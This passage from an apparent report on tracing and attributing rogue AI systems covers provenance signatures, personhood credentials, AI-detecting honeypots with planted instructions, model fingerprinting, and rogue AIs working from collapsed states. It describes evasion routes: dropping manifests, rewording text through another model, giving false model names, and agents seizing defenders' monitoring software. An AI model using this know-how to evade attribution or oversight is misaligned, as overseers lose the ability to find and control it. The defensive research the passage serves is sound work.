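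Revocation works only if validators check for it. C2PA makes the check optional, partly because looking up a certificate online can reveal which one somebody is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer validators to download lists of revoked certificates, which is more private, but the standard forbids using such lists. Nikon revoked the certificate for Horshack's camera in November 2025. Golaszewski and colleagues later found that Adobe's validator still accepted the camera's signature on an AI image. Another validator rejected it, but neither reported that the certificate had been revoked.

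A false positive of this kind can do more harm than an ordinary fake. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* reports an online experiment with 6,114 people in which provenance labels made news images seem more credible. A label would presumably also make a fake with a valid signature seem more credible.

Signatures can also fail on genuine files. An image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's secretary of state passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. That seems right for a signature on its own, but a signature can still be useful alongside other evidence, especially if the investigator can contact the signer.

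### Fifty videos from a war zone

Suppose an investigator receives 50 videos that supposedly show the shelling of a market. Five have a C2PA manifest, and she runs each through two validators.

| Signed video | What she finds | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A | A valid signature from a phone's camera | The phone signed this recording, and nobody has changed the protected parts since |
| B | A valid signature from a news agency, with the phone's recording as an ingredient | The agency shortened a recording, and may still have the rest |
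| C | A valid signature from an AI company, stating that its model made the video | The video is almost certainly synthetic |
| D | One validator accepts the signature and the other rejects it; the camera's maker has revoked its certificates | The signature is no longer good evidence |
| E | The signature is intact, but the video doesn't match the hash | Something changed after signing, perhaps only the compression |

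Video A is the best evidence of the five, but she still has to establish that it shows this market on this day. If the location was in an unprotected part of the file, anyone could have changed it. She can compare the buildings with satellite images and the weather with local records. For video B, she can ask the agency what it cut. The phone's signature on the original would help show that the agency did not add anything.

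Video D could be an authentic recording from a camera whose maker had to revoke all its signing certificates. A timestamp from before anyone discovered the flaw would not be reassuring, because timestamps are too easy to replace. For video E, she should ask the sender for the original file, which may still match its signature.

The other 45 videos have no manifest, but we can infer very little from that. Most of the witnesses probably used phones that don't sign videos, or sent them through an app that removed the manifest. Others may have removed it themselves. The World Privacy Forum points out that C2PA metadata can include the precise location of a recording and details about its creator, and in a war that information could get a witness killed.

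Suppose she expected one video in ten to be synthetic before she checked any signatures, that one genuine video in ten arrives with its manifest intact, and that synthetic videos never have one. By the same arithmetic as for agents without identifiers, an unsigned video then has an 11% chance of being synthetic, up from 10%. She should expect about five of the 45 videos to be synthetic, and if she discarded all 45, she would lose about 40 genuine ones.

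Video C shows that synthetic videos can have manifests too, so a missing manifest is even weaker evidence that a video is synthetic. As with agent identifiers, a missing manifest would be strong evidence only if almost all genuine videos arrived signed. A war zone lacks all three conditions that *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) says this would require: signing tools for all content, platforms that preserve the metadata, and a fairly stable environment without adversaries.

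She can still investigate the 45 by other means. If video A turns out to be from the right place and day, she can look for the same smoke, vehicles and damage in unsigned videos from other angles. Each independent match makes a video more credible, although someone could have made a fake from genuine footage.

She can't learn from any of this which AI made a synthetic video, unless a company signed it, as with video C. A rogue system running its own model would leave out the manifest. It could also use a signing camera to film the video on a screen, if it found someone to hold the camera.

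### Proving that someone is a person

An AI can also deceive people without making any content. A network of AI accounts could repost the most inflammatory of the genuine videos until it seemed that thousands of people were demanding revenge. A website would have no synthetic video to detect, but it could check whether each account belongs to a person.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a way for people to prove this anonymously. The proposal relies on two things they say AI systems cannot do, which are to pass convincingly as a person offline and to break modern cryptography. In one version, a woman who wants to join an online forum would use a credential as follows:

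1. She applies to an issuer, such as a government office. The issuer checks that she is a real person and has not already received a credential from it. It might rely on a passport, a biometric such as an iris scan, or people who already have credentials and can vouch for her.
2. Her phone creates a private key and a public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid credentials, and the private key stays on her phone.
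3. When she joins the forum, her phone proves that it has the private key for one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one. This is a zero-knowledge proof.
4. Her phone also calculates a code from her private key and the forum's name. If she tries to open a second account, the code will be the same and the forum can refuse. At any other website the code will be different.

The issuer does not learn where she uses the credential, and websites cannot link her accounts by comparing codes. The forum can still ban her, because it will recognise her code if she comes back. Adler and colleagues suggest using such credentials in public consultations. In 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to a US government consultation on internet regulation.

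Adler and colleagues also suggest that a signed video's C2PA manifest could include a personhood credential. A witness could then show, without giving a name, that a person vouches for the recording. The investigator would still not know whether that person was telling the truth.

People could also use their credentials to vouch for AI agents. A marketplace might accept an agent only if a person vouched for it, and suspend that person's credential if the agent committed fraud. The marketplace would not learn who the person was, whether or not the agent had committed fraud. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a victim who wants to sue needs to identify the person, which a personhood credential alone does not make possible. The credential is therefore weaker for attribution than an agent identifier tied to a legal name.

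The credential also doesn't prove that a human is typing, because its owner can log in and hand the account to an AI. Its main benefit is to limit how many accounts one person can open, since somebody who wants 10,000 accounts needs thousands of credentials. A rogue AI system that needs only one account has a much easier task, and its copies could share that account.

### Exclusion, sale and the power of issuers

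About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees often struggle to get or keep one. If websites required personhood credentials based on passports, these people would lose access to those sites. Adler and colleagues reply that issuers could use other methods, that websites could reserve the credentials for extra features, and that there should be a fallback for people whose circumstances change. They add that credentials might help some of the 3.3 billion people who have no official digital identity for online transactions.

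The alternatives also have problems. Iris scanners require people to trust whoever collects the scans. Vouching has to start with a group of trusted people, and someone with several circles of friends might get several credentials. Keeping credentials optional protects people who can't get one only as long as websites and their users don't treat everyone without one as a suspected bot.

People might also sell their credentials or have them stolen. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people pass the check and hand their accounts to AIs, much as workers now earn a fraction of a cent for each CAPTCHA they solve for bots. They want websites to limit the number of accounts per credential, and issuers either to make credentials expire quickly or to check regularly that the original owner still has them.

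These measures should work better against the theft of credentials than against their sale. A thief loses access when the credential expires, but a willing seller can renew it for the buyer. If each credential cost $50, for example, a spammer who needed 10,000 might be deterred by the $500,000 total, but a rogue system that needed one account would pay only $50.

Finally, issuers would have a lot of power. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, and an issuer could secretly create credentials for people who don't exist. A website couldn't distinguish the invented credentials, because the proof doesn't reveal which credential somebody is using. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits, public oversight and storing as little personal data as possible. They also want several issuers, so that no single one can exclude a person from the system.

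Having several issuers weakens the limit on how many accounts a person can have. If a website accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential, each person can have up to five accounts. A network of 10,000 accounts would then need only 2,000 people, or a single dishonest issuer. Adler and colleagues accept a small number of credentials per person as a reasonable compromise between preventing mass deception and protecting freedom. Websites would still have to decide which issuers to trust, and people in a country whose registries have failed may have no access to an issuer that foreign websites accept.

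## Recognising a model or agent from its behaviour

A rogue AI system can leave out watermarks, signatures and agent identifiers, but it still has to send commands, write messages and wait for replies. The way it does these things may show that it is an AI, and perhaps which model it is. Investigators can look for these behavioural fingerprints without help from the system or a provider, so the method also works on the self-hosted agents that Chocron and colleagues exclude from their canary protocol. A credential or watermark is therefore worthwhile only if investigators can learn more from it than from the system's behaviour.

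### Telling an AI from a person or a script

Writing style is poor evidence that an AI rather than a person wrote something. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) cites a test in which detectors mistook 48–76% of English exam essays by non-native speakers for AI text. Such a detector could easily make the same mistake with a ransom note written by a non-native speaker. Web traffic can lead to the opposite mistake, taking an AI for a person, because some ordinary commercial agents already imitate people. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found 6 of 30 agents did this.

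A defender can get better evidence with a honeypot, a decoy computer or file that looks valuable but has no legitimate users. Anyone who touches it is suspicious, though they could still be a person, a script or an AI. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, describe one that Palisade Research built to tell them apart. They modified Cowrie, a common decoy that imitates a server accepting remote logins, and added two tests:

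- **Planted instructions.** Text on the server asks any language model reading it to do something unusual. A script can't understand the request, and a person is unlikely to comply. If the visitor obeys, more text asks it to reveal its original instructions.
- **Response time.** A language model can answer a question that would baffle a script, and do so faster than a person could.

By early 2026, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the honeypot had recorded over 21 million connection attempts and identified 14 potential AI agents, three of which both tests confirmed. Those three are much better evidence than the other 11. Even a test that wrongly flagged only one attempt in a million would have produced about 21 false alarms, more than the total number of potential agents.

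The honeypot probably also missed some agents. An agent that ignored the planted text and answered slowly would have looked like a person, and the system was designed to find only fully autonomous agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues infer from the low count that such agents did not yet play a significant part in real attacks, but they note that the honeypot received only a narrow sample of internet traffic, mostly opportunistic scanning of low-value targets. The count is therefore weak evidence about attacks on chosen targets, such as the one on Hugging Face a few months later.

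Planted instructions may also be becoming less effective. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) tested them on five recent models, including Claude Opus 5. In 30 runs, a message on the decoy server asked the attacking agent to report which model it was. No agent gave its real name, and every agent whose reasoning the researchers analysed recognised the message as an attempt to manipulate it. But the agents still sent 27 replies, some empty or with an invented name, so the instructions could still have revealed that a language model was reading them, though not which one.

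Agents can learn to recognise decoys too. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its prompt listed typical clues, and 19% without the list. People do not seem to be much better at avoiding decoys. In a study that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, all 120 professional testers in a network with decoys engaged with the decoys, even when warned.

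To find rogue systems in particular, Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest putting decoys near things those systems would need, such as graphics processors, cloud login details and cryptocurrency wallets. An AI company could also plant files that look like model weights and raise an alarm when anything opens or moves them. This might be the most valuable decoy, because it could catch a system before it escaped, while the company still had its logs and could switch it off.

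### Getting an intruder to write

Identifying a model is easiest when the investigator can question it. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier method, LLMmap, which sends eight chosen questions to a chatbot or similar application and identifies the model version from the answers. They also summarise work by Sun and colleagues, who used only the text of responses to tell five companies' models apart with 97% accuracy.

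An intruder doesn't answer an investigator's questions and leaves behind mostly commands, but these can be distinctive too. A method called Trace identified the right model family in 98% of sessions from the commands that agents typed on a decoy system. However, it chose among only seven models, one per family, and the researchers trained and tested it on a single scenario.

Pasquini and colleagues wanted a method that would also work when the attacker's task and harness (the software around the model) were unfamiliar. They built decoys on which an agent has to write something to get what it wants. One imitates a server that holds access keys for a group of substations, and works as follows:

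1. The agent connects, and the server asks which model it is using, as if this were a technical requirement. It rejects obvious placeholders.
2. The agent requests the keys. The server first demands three short documents: an entry for the operator's log, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change.
3. The agent writes them and receives worthless keys.
4. The defender breaks the documents into sequences of two to five characters and gives more weight to the rarer ones. The result is a profile of the writing, which the defender compares with the average profile of each known model.

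If the name the agent gave looks genuine, the defender accepts it. Otherwise, the defender picks the model whose writing is most similar to the agent's. The table shows the share of runs in which this method identified the correct model out of 15. A second decoy imitates an office that approves technical changes.

| Decoy | Evidence | Familiar tasks and harnesses | New task | New harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
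| Key server | Name given | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Key server | Writing | 45% | 36% | 41% |
| Key server | Both | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Change office | Name given | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Change office | Writing | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| Change office | Both | 92% | 92% | 92% |

Guessing would be right about 7% of the time, so the writing does help identify the model, but most of the accuracy comes from agents giving their names. Identification from writing also works much better for some models than for others. Across the decoys, it was correct in 81% of runs for Grok 4.6 and 21% for GLM-5.3.

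A model the defender has never seen is a bigger problem. The method always picks the nearest known profile, so it would mislabel an unreleased model as either a related model or an unrelated one. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal OpenAI prototype, and no outsider could have had a profile of it. Defenders would also have no profile of an escaped copy of an unreleased model.

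Pasquini and colleagues have begun putting their decoys on the open internet. One decoy identified an attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. That model was not among the 15 models, so the identification probably depends on the name the agent gave.

### Agents that give a false name

Even agents with no instructions to hide gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, usually that of a retired model. Thirteen of the 15 models called themselves an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at some point, and one Grok 4.6 agent gave 41 different names in 123 attempts to connect, not counting variant spellings. Taking the first name as true identified the right model in 76% of runs. Skipping placeholders and names often used by other models raised this to 89%.

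Pasquini and colleagues then told agents running on six models to give a particular false name, and the agents did so in 92% of runs. Accuracy based on names fell from 95% to 8%, while accuracy based on writing fell only from 81% to 77%. (Both writing figures are higher than those in the table, partly because the agents had a single task that was already familiar to the classifier.) The researchers propose believing a name only if the defender already has a writing profile for that model. This rule brought overall accuracy back up to 79%.

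This remedy rejected all three false names in the test only because they belonged to models without a profile. It would accept an agent that falsely gave the name of a well-known model that has one. A safer rule would compare the agent's writing with the named model's profile and treat a mismatch as a warning, although for a model like GLM-5.3 the writing is too weak as evidence to show whether the name is true.

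The agents also weren't told to disguise their style. If a system had a second model reword its documents, they would probably carry the second model's fingerprint instead of its own. Rewording a few short documents would take little effort.

### Recognising the software around the model

An agent's behaviour depends partly on its harness. Some harnesses shorten passwords and keys before the model sees them, so an agent that tries to log in with a shortened key reveals that it uses one of these harnesses. Harnesses also differ in how long they wait for a slow command. A decoy can test this by leaving a request unanswered for 150 seconds and recording whether and when the client gives up.

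Pasquini and colleagues used several such tests to identify the right one of four harnesses in 92% of runs. They had worked out the rules by reading the source code of about twenty harnesses. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so its 96% result may partly reflect the model's behaviour.

Many people use the same popular harnesses, so identifying a harness helps only a little in finding the operator. It could be more useful for linking incidents. In the tests by Air and colleagues, each copy of a model brought its harness along, so a family of copies would share both the model and harness fingerprints. Investigators who found the same unusual combination in five countries could suspect a connection, but they could not tell how many copies were at work. A system that rewrote its harness would break at least the harness part of the link.

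### Testing whether one model descends from another

An escaped system may change its weights, for example by training itself for a new task. Someone who can question the changed model, perhaps because it offers a paid service online, can test whether it descends from a known one. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models customised in the usual ways stay measurably more similar to their parent than to unrelated models. *Stemma* (2026) builds a fingerprint from the original model's scores for each possible next token, but needs only text from the suspect. The method assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect to detect the test questions or alter its answers, but a system in hiding might well adapt itself in these ways.

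Similarity can also mislead. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that two models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and one derived from it. The paper instead uses the order of the training data, which developers normally shuffle. A model predicts text it saw late in training slightly better than text it saw early. If a suspect model also predicts the later examples better, it probably comes from the same training run, because an unrelated model's predictions should not follow that shuffled order.

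They tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, an unrelated model would have had at most about a one in 100 million chance of matching the order so well. Fine-tuning therefore damages this fingerprint much less than it damages the watermarks in weights described earlier. But the tester needs the developer's records of its training data, and must obtain or estimate the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to particular texts.

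### What a developer can do with the original weights

Usually the investigator has only some text. If a closed model has escaped, its developer still has the original weights and can use them to calculate exactly how likely the model is to produce that text. Anyone can do this for an open-weight model. Outsiders can approximate the calculation for a closed model by sampling its output many times, but not if the model was never released, because they need access to it.

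The probability means little on its own, since any particular long text is very improbable. The useful quantity is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the text under the lost model / probability of the text under another candidate

Suppose a ransom note has 500 tokens, and the lost model gives each one a probability that is on average 2% higher than a rival model does. The whole note is then 1.02^500, or about 20,000, times more probable under the lost model. If the investigator had initially thought the rival 1,000 times more likely to be the source, the lost model would now be about 20 times more likely. A 100-token note would be only about 7 times more probable under the lost model.

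The ratio compares two candidates and could strongly favour one of them even if neither wrote the text. Radvand and colleagues have a test for cases where the alternative source is unknown. It measures how improbable the text is under the model, on average per token, and checks whether that is close to the average for the model's own output. They prove that the chances of wrongly attributing the text to the model and of wrongly ruling the model out both shrink exponentially as the text gets longer, provided the other source is distinguishable from the model. The test also performed well in their experiments on texts of practical length, including after many kinds of deliberate editing.

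An escaped system raises two further difficulties. If its weights have changed, the original weights will fit its text less well. The probability of a text also depends on what the model had read beforehand, such as its instructions and the victim's emails, and the developer won't have most of that material.

Kuditipudi and colleagues come closest to testing the developer's position. They assume that the developer has only text, written in response to an unknown prompt, by a model that may have changed since it left the developer's control. The developer repeats the last part of the original model's training, perhaps 1%, several times with the data in a different order each time, to produce several close variants of the model. If the text is clearly more probable under the original than under these variants, it probably came from the original or a model derived from it. A few hundred tokens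 can be enough. A version of the test without retraining takes less compute but needs several hundred thousand tokens.

For a model trained with 10^26 operations, training ten siblings would take about 10^25 operations in total, or around five weeks on 1,000 of the eight-chip servers in the earlier cloud example. A large developer could do this after a serious escape. However, ten siblings are too few to calculate the false-positive rate exactly. An unrelated text has a 1 in 11 chance of fitting the original better than any sibling, so stronger claims need either far more siblings or an approximation.

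The likelihood approach has worked on known models, but it has not been tried on a real case because no developer has publicly reported losing a model in this way. The experiments by Kuditipudi and colleagues used fairly small open models. As with watermarks, an intruder's commands would be harder to attribute than prose.

If the model is commercially available, a match could also mean that an ordinary customer used it to write the text. The developer can check by searching its logs for the same words. If complete logs for that period don't contain the text, somebody may be running a copy of the model elsewhere. The developer's logs would be incomplete, however, if some customers had zero data retention or if a cloud company hosted the model and kept its own logs.

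### When an AI looks like a known hacking group

Security analysts often identify the group behind an intrusion by the techniques it used. MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes a catalogue of attack techniques that lists which ones each known group uses. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could imitate five of these groups: three linked to Russia, one to China and one to North Korea. Claude Opus 4.6 played the attacker in 20 experiments on two simulated networks, each with an AI defender.

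In all ten experiments on a company network, the attacking agents broke in deeply enough to show a wide range of techniques. The share of these techniques that appeared in the official profile of the group the agent was imitating ranged from 55% for the North Korean group Lazarus to 80% for the Russian group APT29. On the better-separated military network, the defences mostly held, and the agents rarely got past generic first steps that fit any group. Balassone and colleagues write that defenders never detected three of the 20 attacks, though their table of detection times lists four as undetected.

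Balassone and colleagues conclude that attribution by technique is collapsing, but their results support a weaker claim. Of the techniques in a group's profile that could be used on the test networks, the agents used at most 34%, and the researchers describe the overall behaviour as too generic to tell the groups apart. The profiles also overlap, so an attacker who imitated nobody would match many of the entries. A match of 55–80% with the intended group therefore doesn't show that an analyst would choose that group over the others.

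The agents also left out things that analysts would expect from the real groups, including custom malware and efforts to destroy evidence. In eight of the ten company-network experiments, they took over the defender's monitoring software, a technique that appears in none of the profiles. This might be characteristic of AI attackers, or the software might just have been easy to take over on that network. The experiments used one attacking model and one main harness, so they can't show which explanation is right. The same model also drafted the reports that matched its actions to techniques, although a person checked them.

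Even imperfect imitation makes a match weaker evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of a group's real intrusions fit its profile, compared with 2% of everyone else's. A match then multiplies the odds that the group was responsible by 40. If AI agents raise the 2% to 20%, the same match multiplies the odds by only four. An analyst who kept using the old figures could confidently mistake an AI for a known human group. Governments base sanctions and criminal charges on such judgements, so a state could be punished for the actions of an AI it had never heard of.

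Techniques alone are a poor reason to name a government or rule out an AI. Analysts have other evidence, such as stolen data that later turns up with a particular buyer.

### Whether anyone is directing it

An investigator might establish from an intruder's behaviour that it is an AI, probably a Qwen model, running in a familiar harness. None of this shows whether a person controls it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that distinguishing highly autonomous agents under human control from those outside it is an unsolved problem.

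Extensive independent activity by AI agents doesn't show whether a person directed an attack. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, AI agents did about 80–90% of the work, but people chose the targets and ran the operation. A victim would have seen almost nothing except the agents' actions. Nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face, but the company could not tell this from its own records.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that an agent that pauses at important decisions may be waiting for a person to review its work. But it may also be waiting for another agent or a slow program, or it could be adding pauses to seem human-directed. A lack of pauses is also weak evidence that no person is behind the agent, because a criminal can give an agent a goal and return days later to collect the money.

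The system's apparent goals are also ambiguous. A rogue AI needs computing power and money, but so do thieves who steal servers to mine cryptocurrency, and decoys that offer these things will attract both.

The most direct evidence would be the agent's own instructions, which the Palisade honeypot tries to extract. Instructions such as "send the proceeds to this account" would suggest that a person was directing the agent, at least at the start. However, recent agents resist requests to reveal their instructions, and one that complied could make them up. Even if the instructions were real, another AI might have written them, or a person might have written them and since lost control of the agent, which the text would not show.

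## What changes when the system works from a collapsed state

When an intruder's behaviour doesn't reveal who is directing it, investigators usually ask for help in the place it seems to be working from. Local police can question a building's owner, and a phone company can look up a number. In a collapsed state, the records may not exist, or the people who keep them may work for the armed group that protects the intruder. But the intruder needs services from companies in other countries, and those companies keep their own records.

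### What the state no longer does

Customer verification, company registers and SIM registration (which ties a phone number to a person) all start from identity papers, and most Somalis have none. The national identity authority estimates that about 85% of citizens lack a legal identity, according to Biometric Update's *Somalia walking a thorny road to an inclusive national digital ID system*. A 2020 survey, cited in UNICEF's *Giving Every Child a Legal Identity* (2025), found that only 3% of children under five had a registered birth and 0.3% had a birth certificate.

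Somalia is rebuilding these records. Its identity authority announced in November 2025 that it had issued over one million ID cards, according to the European Union asylum agency's page *Cards issued and NIRA offices*. That is about 5% of a population of 19.7 million. The target is 15 million people by the end of 2029, according to eTrade for all. For now, a foreign cloud company that requires identity papers would turn away most honest Somali applicants. If it accepts a letter from a local business instead, it may have no reliable register to check the letter against.

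Records can also survive a collapse and pass to people who would misuse them. The Norwegian company Telenor sold its mobile network in Myanmar in March 2022, a year after the military coup. Чжан (2026), in the Russian-language article *Что остаётся после ухода операторов связи*, explains that whoever buys a phone company also gets its subscribers' location data, device logs and call-interception systems. In September 2026, Norwegian authorities opened a criminal investigation into whether Telenor had aided crimes against humanity. A foreign investigator could ask the network's new owner to identify a phone number's subscriber, but would have to consider who else might see the request.

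Foreign courts also have trouble getting evidence from a collapsed state. A court normally sends its request to the other country's government. Yemen and Libya have both had rival governments, so the court has to choose one, and that government may not control the area where the evidence is. American prosecutors found a way around this in Myanmar, where they sought warrants in November 2025 to seize satellite terminals at a scam compound, according to the US Department of Justice's *New Scam Center Strike Force Battles Southeast Asian Crypto Investment Fraud*. The prosecutors could not reach the terminals, but the terminals needed service from an American company to work.

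Engineers who trace an attack to another country often report it to that country's computer emergency response team (CERT), which warns whoever runs the network. If there is no working CERT, the engineers can still look up which network operator holds an internet address, because regional registries outside the country keep those records. They then depend on the operator to tell them which customer was using the address.

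Someone also has to visit the building. When Myanmar's army raided KK Park, a scam compound on the Thai border, in October 2025, it reported more than 260 unregistered buildings, according to Castanet's *Myanmar military raids major cybercrime center, detains over 2,000 people*. Inspectors could hardly have overlooked them. But a militia affiliated with the same army was protecting the compound, according to US and European sanctions notices cited in the Associated Press' *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* (2026).

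### What a rogue system would lack there

Computers are also hard to run in a collapsed state. An eight-chip server like the one in the earlier cloud example draws about 10 kilowatts when busy, and cooling might add 3 more. Where the grid is unreliable, a diesel generator that burns 0.3 litres per kilowatt-hour would need about 94 litres a day. At an assumed $1 a litre, the fuel would cost about $34,000 a year, much less than the $140,000 it costs to rent such a server abroad.

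Getting a server and keeping it running is therefore a bigger obstacle than fuel prices. Somebody has to buy the server, smuggle it in, keep the generator running and guard the equipment against theft. If a chip or a power supply fails, the replacement has to be smuggled in too. An AI system can't do any of this itself, so it would need local helpers, and they would know where the machine was.

A smaller system would be easier to power. A gaming computer that can run the compressed 27-billion-parameter Qwen model might draw half a kilowatt, which about eight solar panels and some batteries could supply.

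Slow connections would limit copying more than everyday work. By the earlier estimate, a server running 90 agents could produce about 16,000 tokens a second, which takes less than one megabit a second to send as text. ISPreview's *Starlink Asks Some LEO Satellite Broadband Customers to Show Passports* (2026) puts a British household's upload speed on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, at around 15–35 megabits a second. At those speeds, sending the 119 gigabytes of the largest model that Air and colleagues tested would take between 8 and 18 hours. In their tests, one replication took 30 to 60 minutes.

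### The companies it would still depend on

The scam compounds in Myanmar show how much a criminal operation in a lawless area can depend on foreign companies. Criminal groups run online fraud there on an industrial scale, often with trafficked workers. CNA's *Four days to make victims fall in love*, which carries an investigation by the Associated Press and the US television programme Frontline, reports that the groups relied on the carriers Cogent and AT&T and the cloud companies DigitalOcean and Oracle, among others. Companies registered in the US carried one in five of some 200,000 connections from devices at four compounds. The scammers also used software built on ChatGPT and Gemini.

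| Company | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite operator | A terminal's position, account and data use | Switch off the terminal |
| Transit or undersea-cable carrier | Internet addresses and amounts of traffic | Stop carrying the traffic |
| Cloud company | The account, payments and use of the hardware | Shut down the server |
| AI provider | Prompts and responses, if it keeps logs | Ban the account |
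| Cryptocurrency exchange or stablecoin issuer | Wallets and transfers | Freeze the money |

Stablecoins are digital tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar. They would suit an AI system because it can hold them without a bank account, but the companies that issue the main ones can freeze them. By November 2025, American prosecutors had seized $401 million in cryptocurrency from scam schemes, according to the US Department of Justice. The department's later announcement, *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers*, reports $700 million in restrained cryptocurrency.

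Each company has only part of the evidence. Internet carriers told the Associated Press (AP) that they can't see the content of their traffic. OpenAI found and banned three scam accounts only after AP reporters shared what they knew. In May 2026, US investigators brought several companies together in Washington and gave them specific targets to look for. The IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026) reports that the effort disrupted more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts, shut down servers and froze $3.8 million.

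A similar operation in Bangkok in December cut illegal connections to 40 compounds and identified 1,210 internet addresses and 422 digital wallets, according to The Thaiger's *Thai police, FBI, Meta cut internet to Myanmar scam centres*. Hugging Face and OpenAI lacked this kind of shared channel in July 2026. The companies in Washington took part voluntarily, however, and started from a list of known compounds, and nobody would have such a list for a rogue AI.

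### How SpaceX cut off the scam compounds

In February 2025, Thailand cut the cross-border power and internet links that the compounds in Myanmar had been using, and the scammers turned to Starlink. SpaceX had no licence to operate in Myanmar, so people bought terminals in other countries and smuggled them in. The Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* cites International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking charity, which recorded 2,492 Starlink connections at eight major compounds in April 2025, more than double the figure a year earlier.

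The Dhaka Tribune reports that Starlink was Myanmar's most popular internet provider every day from 3 July to 1 October, based on estimates by APNIC, the regional internet registry. The advocacy group Human Rights Myanmar calls such claims misleading, but agrees that Starlink is often the only connection in conflict zones.

SpaceX came under pressure. A US senator wrote to Musk in July, and a congressional committee began an investigation. In mid-October the news agency AFP published drone footage of long rows of Starlink dishes on the roofs of KK Park. On 20 October, Myanmar's state media reported that the army had raided the compound, detained 2,198 people and seized 30 sets of Starlink equipment.

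SpaceX announced within two days that it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals "in the vicinity of suspected 'scam centers'". According to Tuoi Tre News' *SpaceX cuts off 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centers*, the announcement did not give the date of the disconnections. Starlink's estimated share of Myanmar's internet users fell from up to 14% in the summer to under 7% by 10 November. But The Star's *Starlink, utilised by Myanmar scam centres, sees usage fall nationwide* (2025) shows that the fall began at the end of September, before AFP's footage and the announcement of the raid. SpaceX may already have been disconnecting terminals, or something else may have reduced their use.

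SpaceX did not need help from Myanmar's authorities to do this. It didn't need to know who the users were, because a terminal's position was enough. The same would be true of a rogue AI using a satellite link, provided somebody had told SpaceX which building to look at.

### What happened after the cut-off

The compounds mostly survived. In November 2025, The Star reported that three-quarters of KK Park still looked intact from above, and the Stimson Center mentions reports that SpaceX had missed some terminals there. In January, some devices that had been active in KK Park before the raid reappeared at a new compound near Hpakalu. The Associated Press checked satellite images of 25 compounds that had appeared or grown since the crackdown and found that at least 13 had used Starlink addresses in the spring of 2026. A UN report of July 2026, quoted in The Straits Times' *Myanmar leader says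 Starlink used by scam centres*, said law enforcement had "displaced and dispersed" the scam networks.

SpaceX then introduced broader rules. Anyone using Starlink outside their home country must now submit a passport and a live portrait, and some business customers need a company registration document. From July 2026, terminals stop working after 30 days abroad. This affects nearly every Starlink user in Myanmar, since nobody can register a terminal there.

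The scammers near the border town of Myawaddy found another connection within weeks. By August they had switched to fibre-optic cables from the town, according to Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails*. They had previously paid up to 300,000 baht for a Starlink terminal that normally costs about 30,000.

Civilians have fewer alternatives. The government has cut phone and internet lines in over 40% of Myanmar's townships. Radio Free Asia's *No internet, no advance warning* (2026) cites an estimate by Athan, a free-expression group, that more than 20% of the country's Starlink devices lost service between June and October. On 7 November, an air strike on a village in Sagaing killed 11 people, including four children. A resident said a warning had gone out but did not reach the village, because it no longer had Starlink.

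Later that month, more than 120 Starlink terminals went offline in Rakhine State, far from the scam compounds (DVB, *Satellite internet blackout in Rakhine State as 120 Starlink terminals go offline*, 2026). Internazionale's *La ribellione indebolita dai capricci di Starlink* (2026) cites aid workers who say a newly smuggled terminal can cost up to $8,500, and mentions rumours of a US list of approved users that nobody knows how to join.

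A similar measure worked much better in Ukraine. Russian forces were using Starlink on attack drones, so in February 2026 SpaceX cut off every terminal that was not registered in Ukraine. hromadske's *Ukraine to create Starlink 'white list' via ASCs, Diia and DELTA system* explains that civilians could register at government service centres, businesses through a state website and soldiers through a military system. According to OSW, a Polish research institute, most Ukrainian users registered in time and the cut-off caused Ukraine's forces no serious problems. SpaceX could distinguish legitimate users because a working state had identified them.

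A rogue AI with money would probably cope with a cut-off about as well as the scammers did. Without a government to vouch for the other users, the cut-off would mostly hurt people who have nothing to do with the AI.

### Three ways to use a collapsed state

Suppose the suspicious traffic that the network engineer traced to a collapsed state does come from a rogue AI, an escaped commercial model that supports itself through online fraud. How much progress the engineer can make depends on where its copies run.

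The system might rent servers in Germany by paying three people in the collapsed state to open cloud accounts for import businesses. The cloud company asks for registration papers and receives some, but cannot check them. It may still be able to tell from payment and login records that the three accounts belong together. Because of the collapse, police may never question the account holders, but the servers are in a country with working courts. With a court order, investigators could copy the weights and ask AI developers whether they recognise them. If one does, investigators will have found an organisation that may be held responsible for the system, even though they could not trace it through the customers' names.

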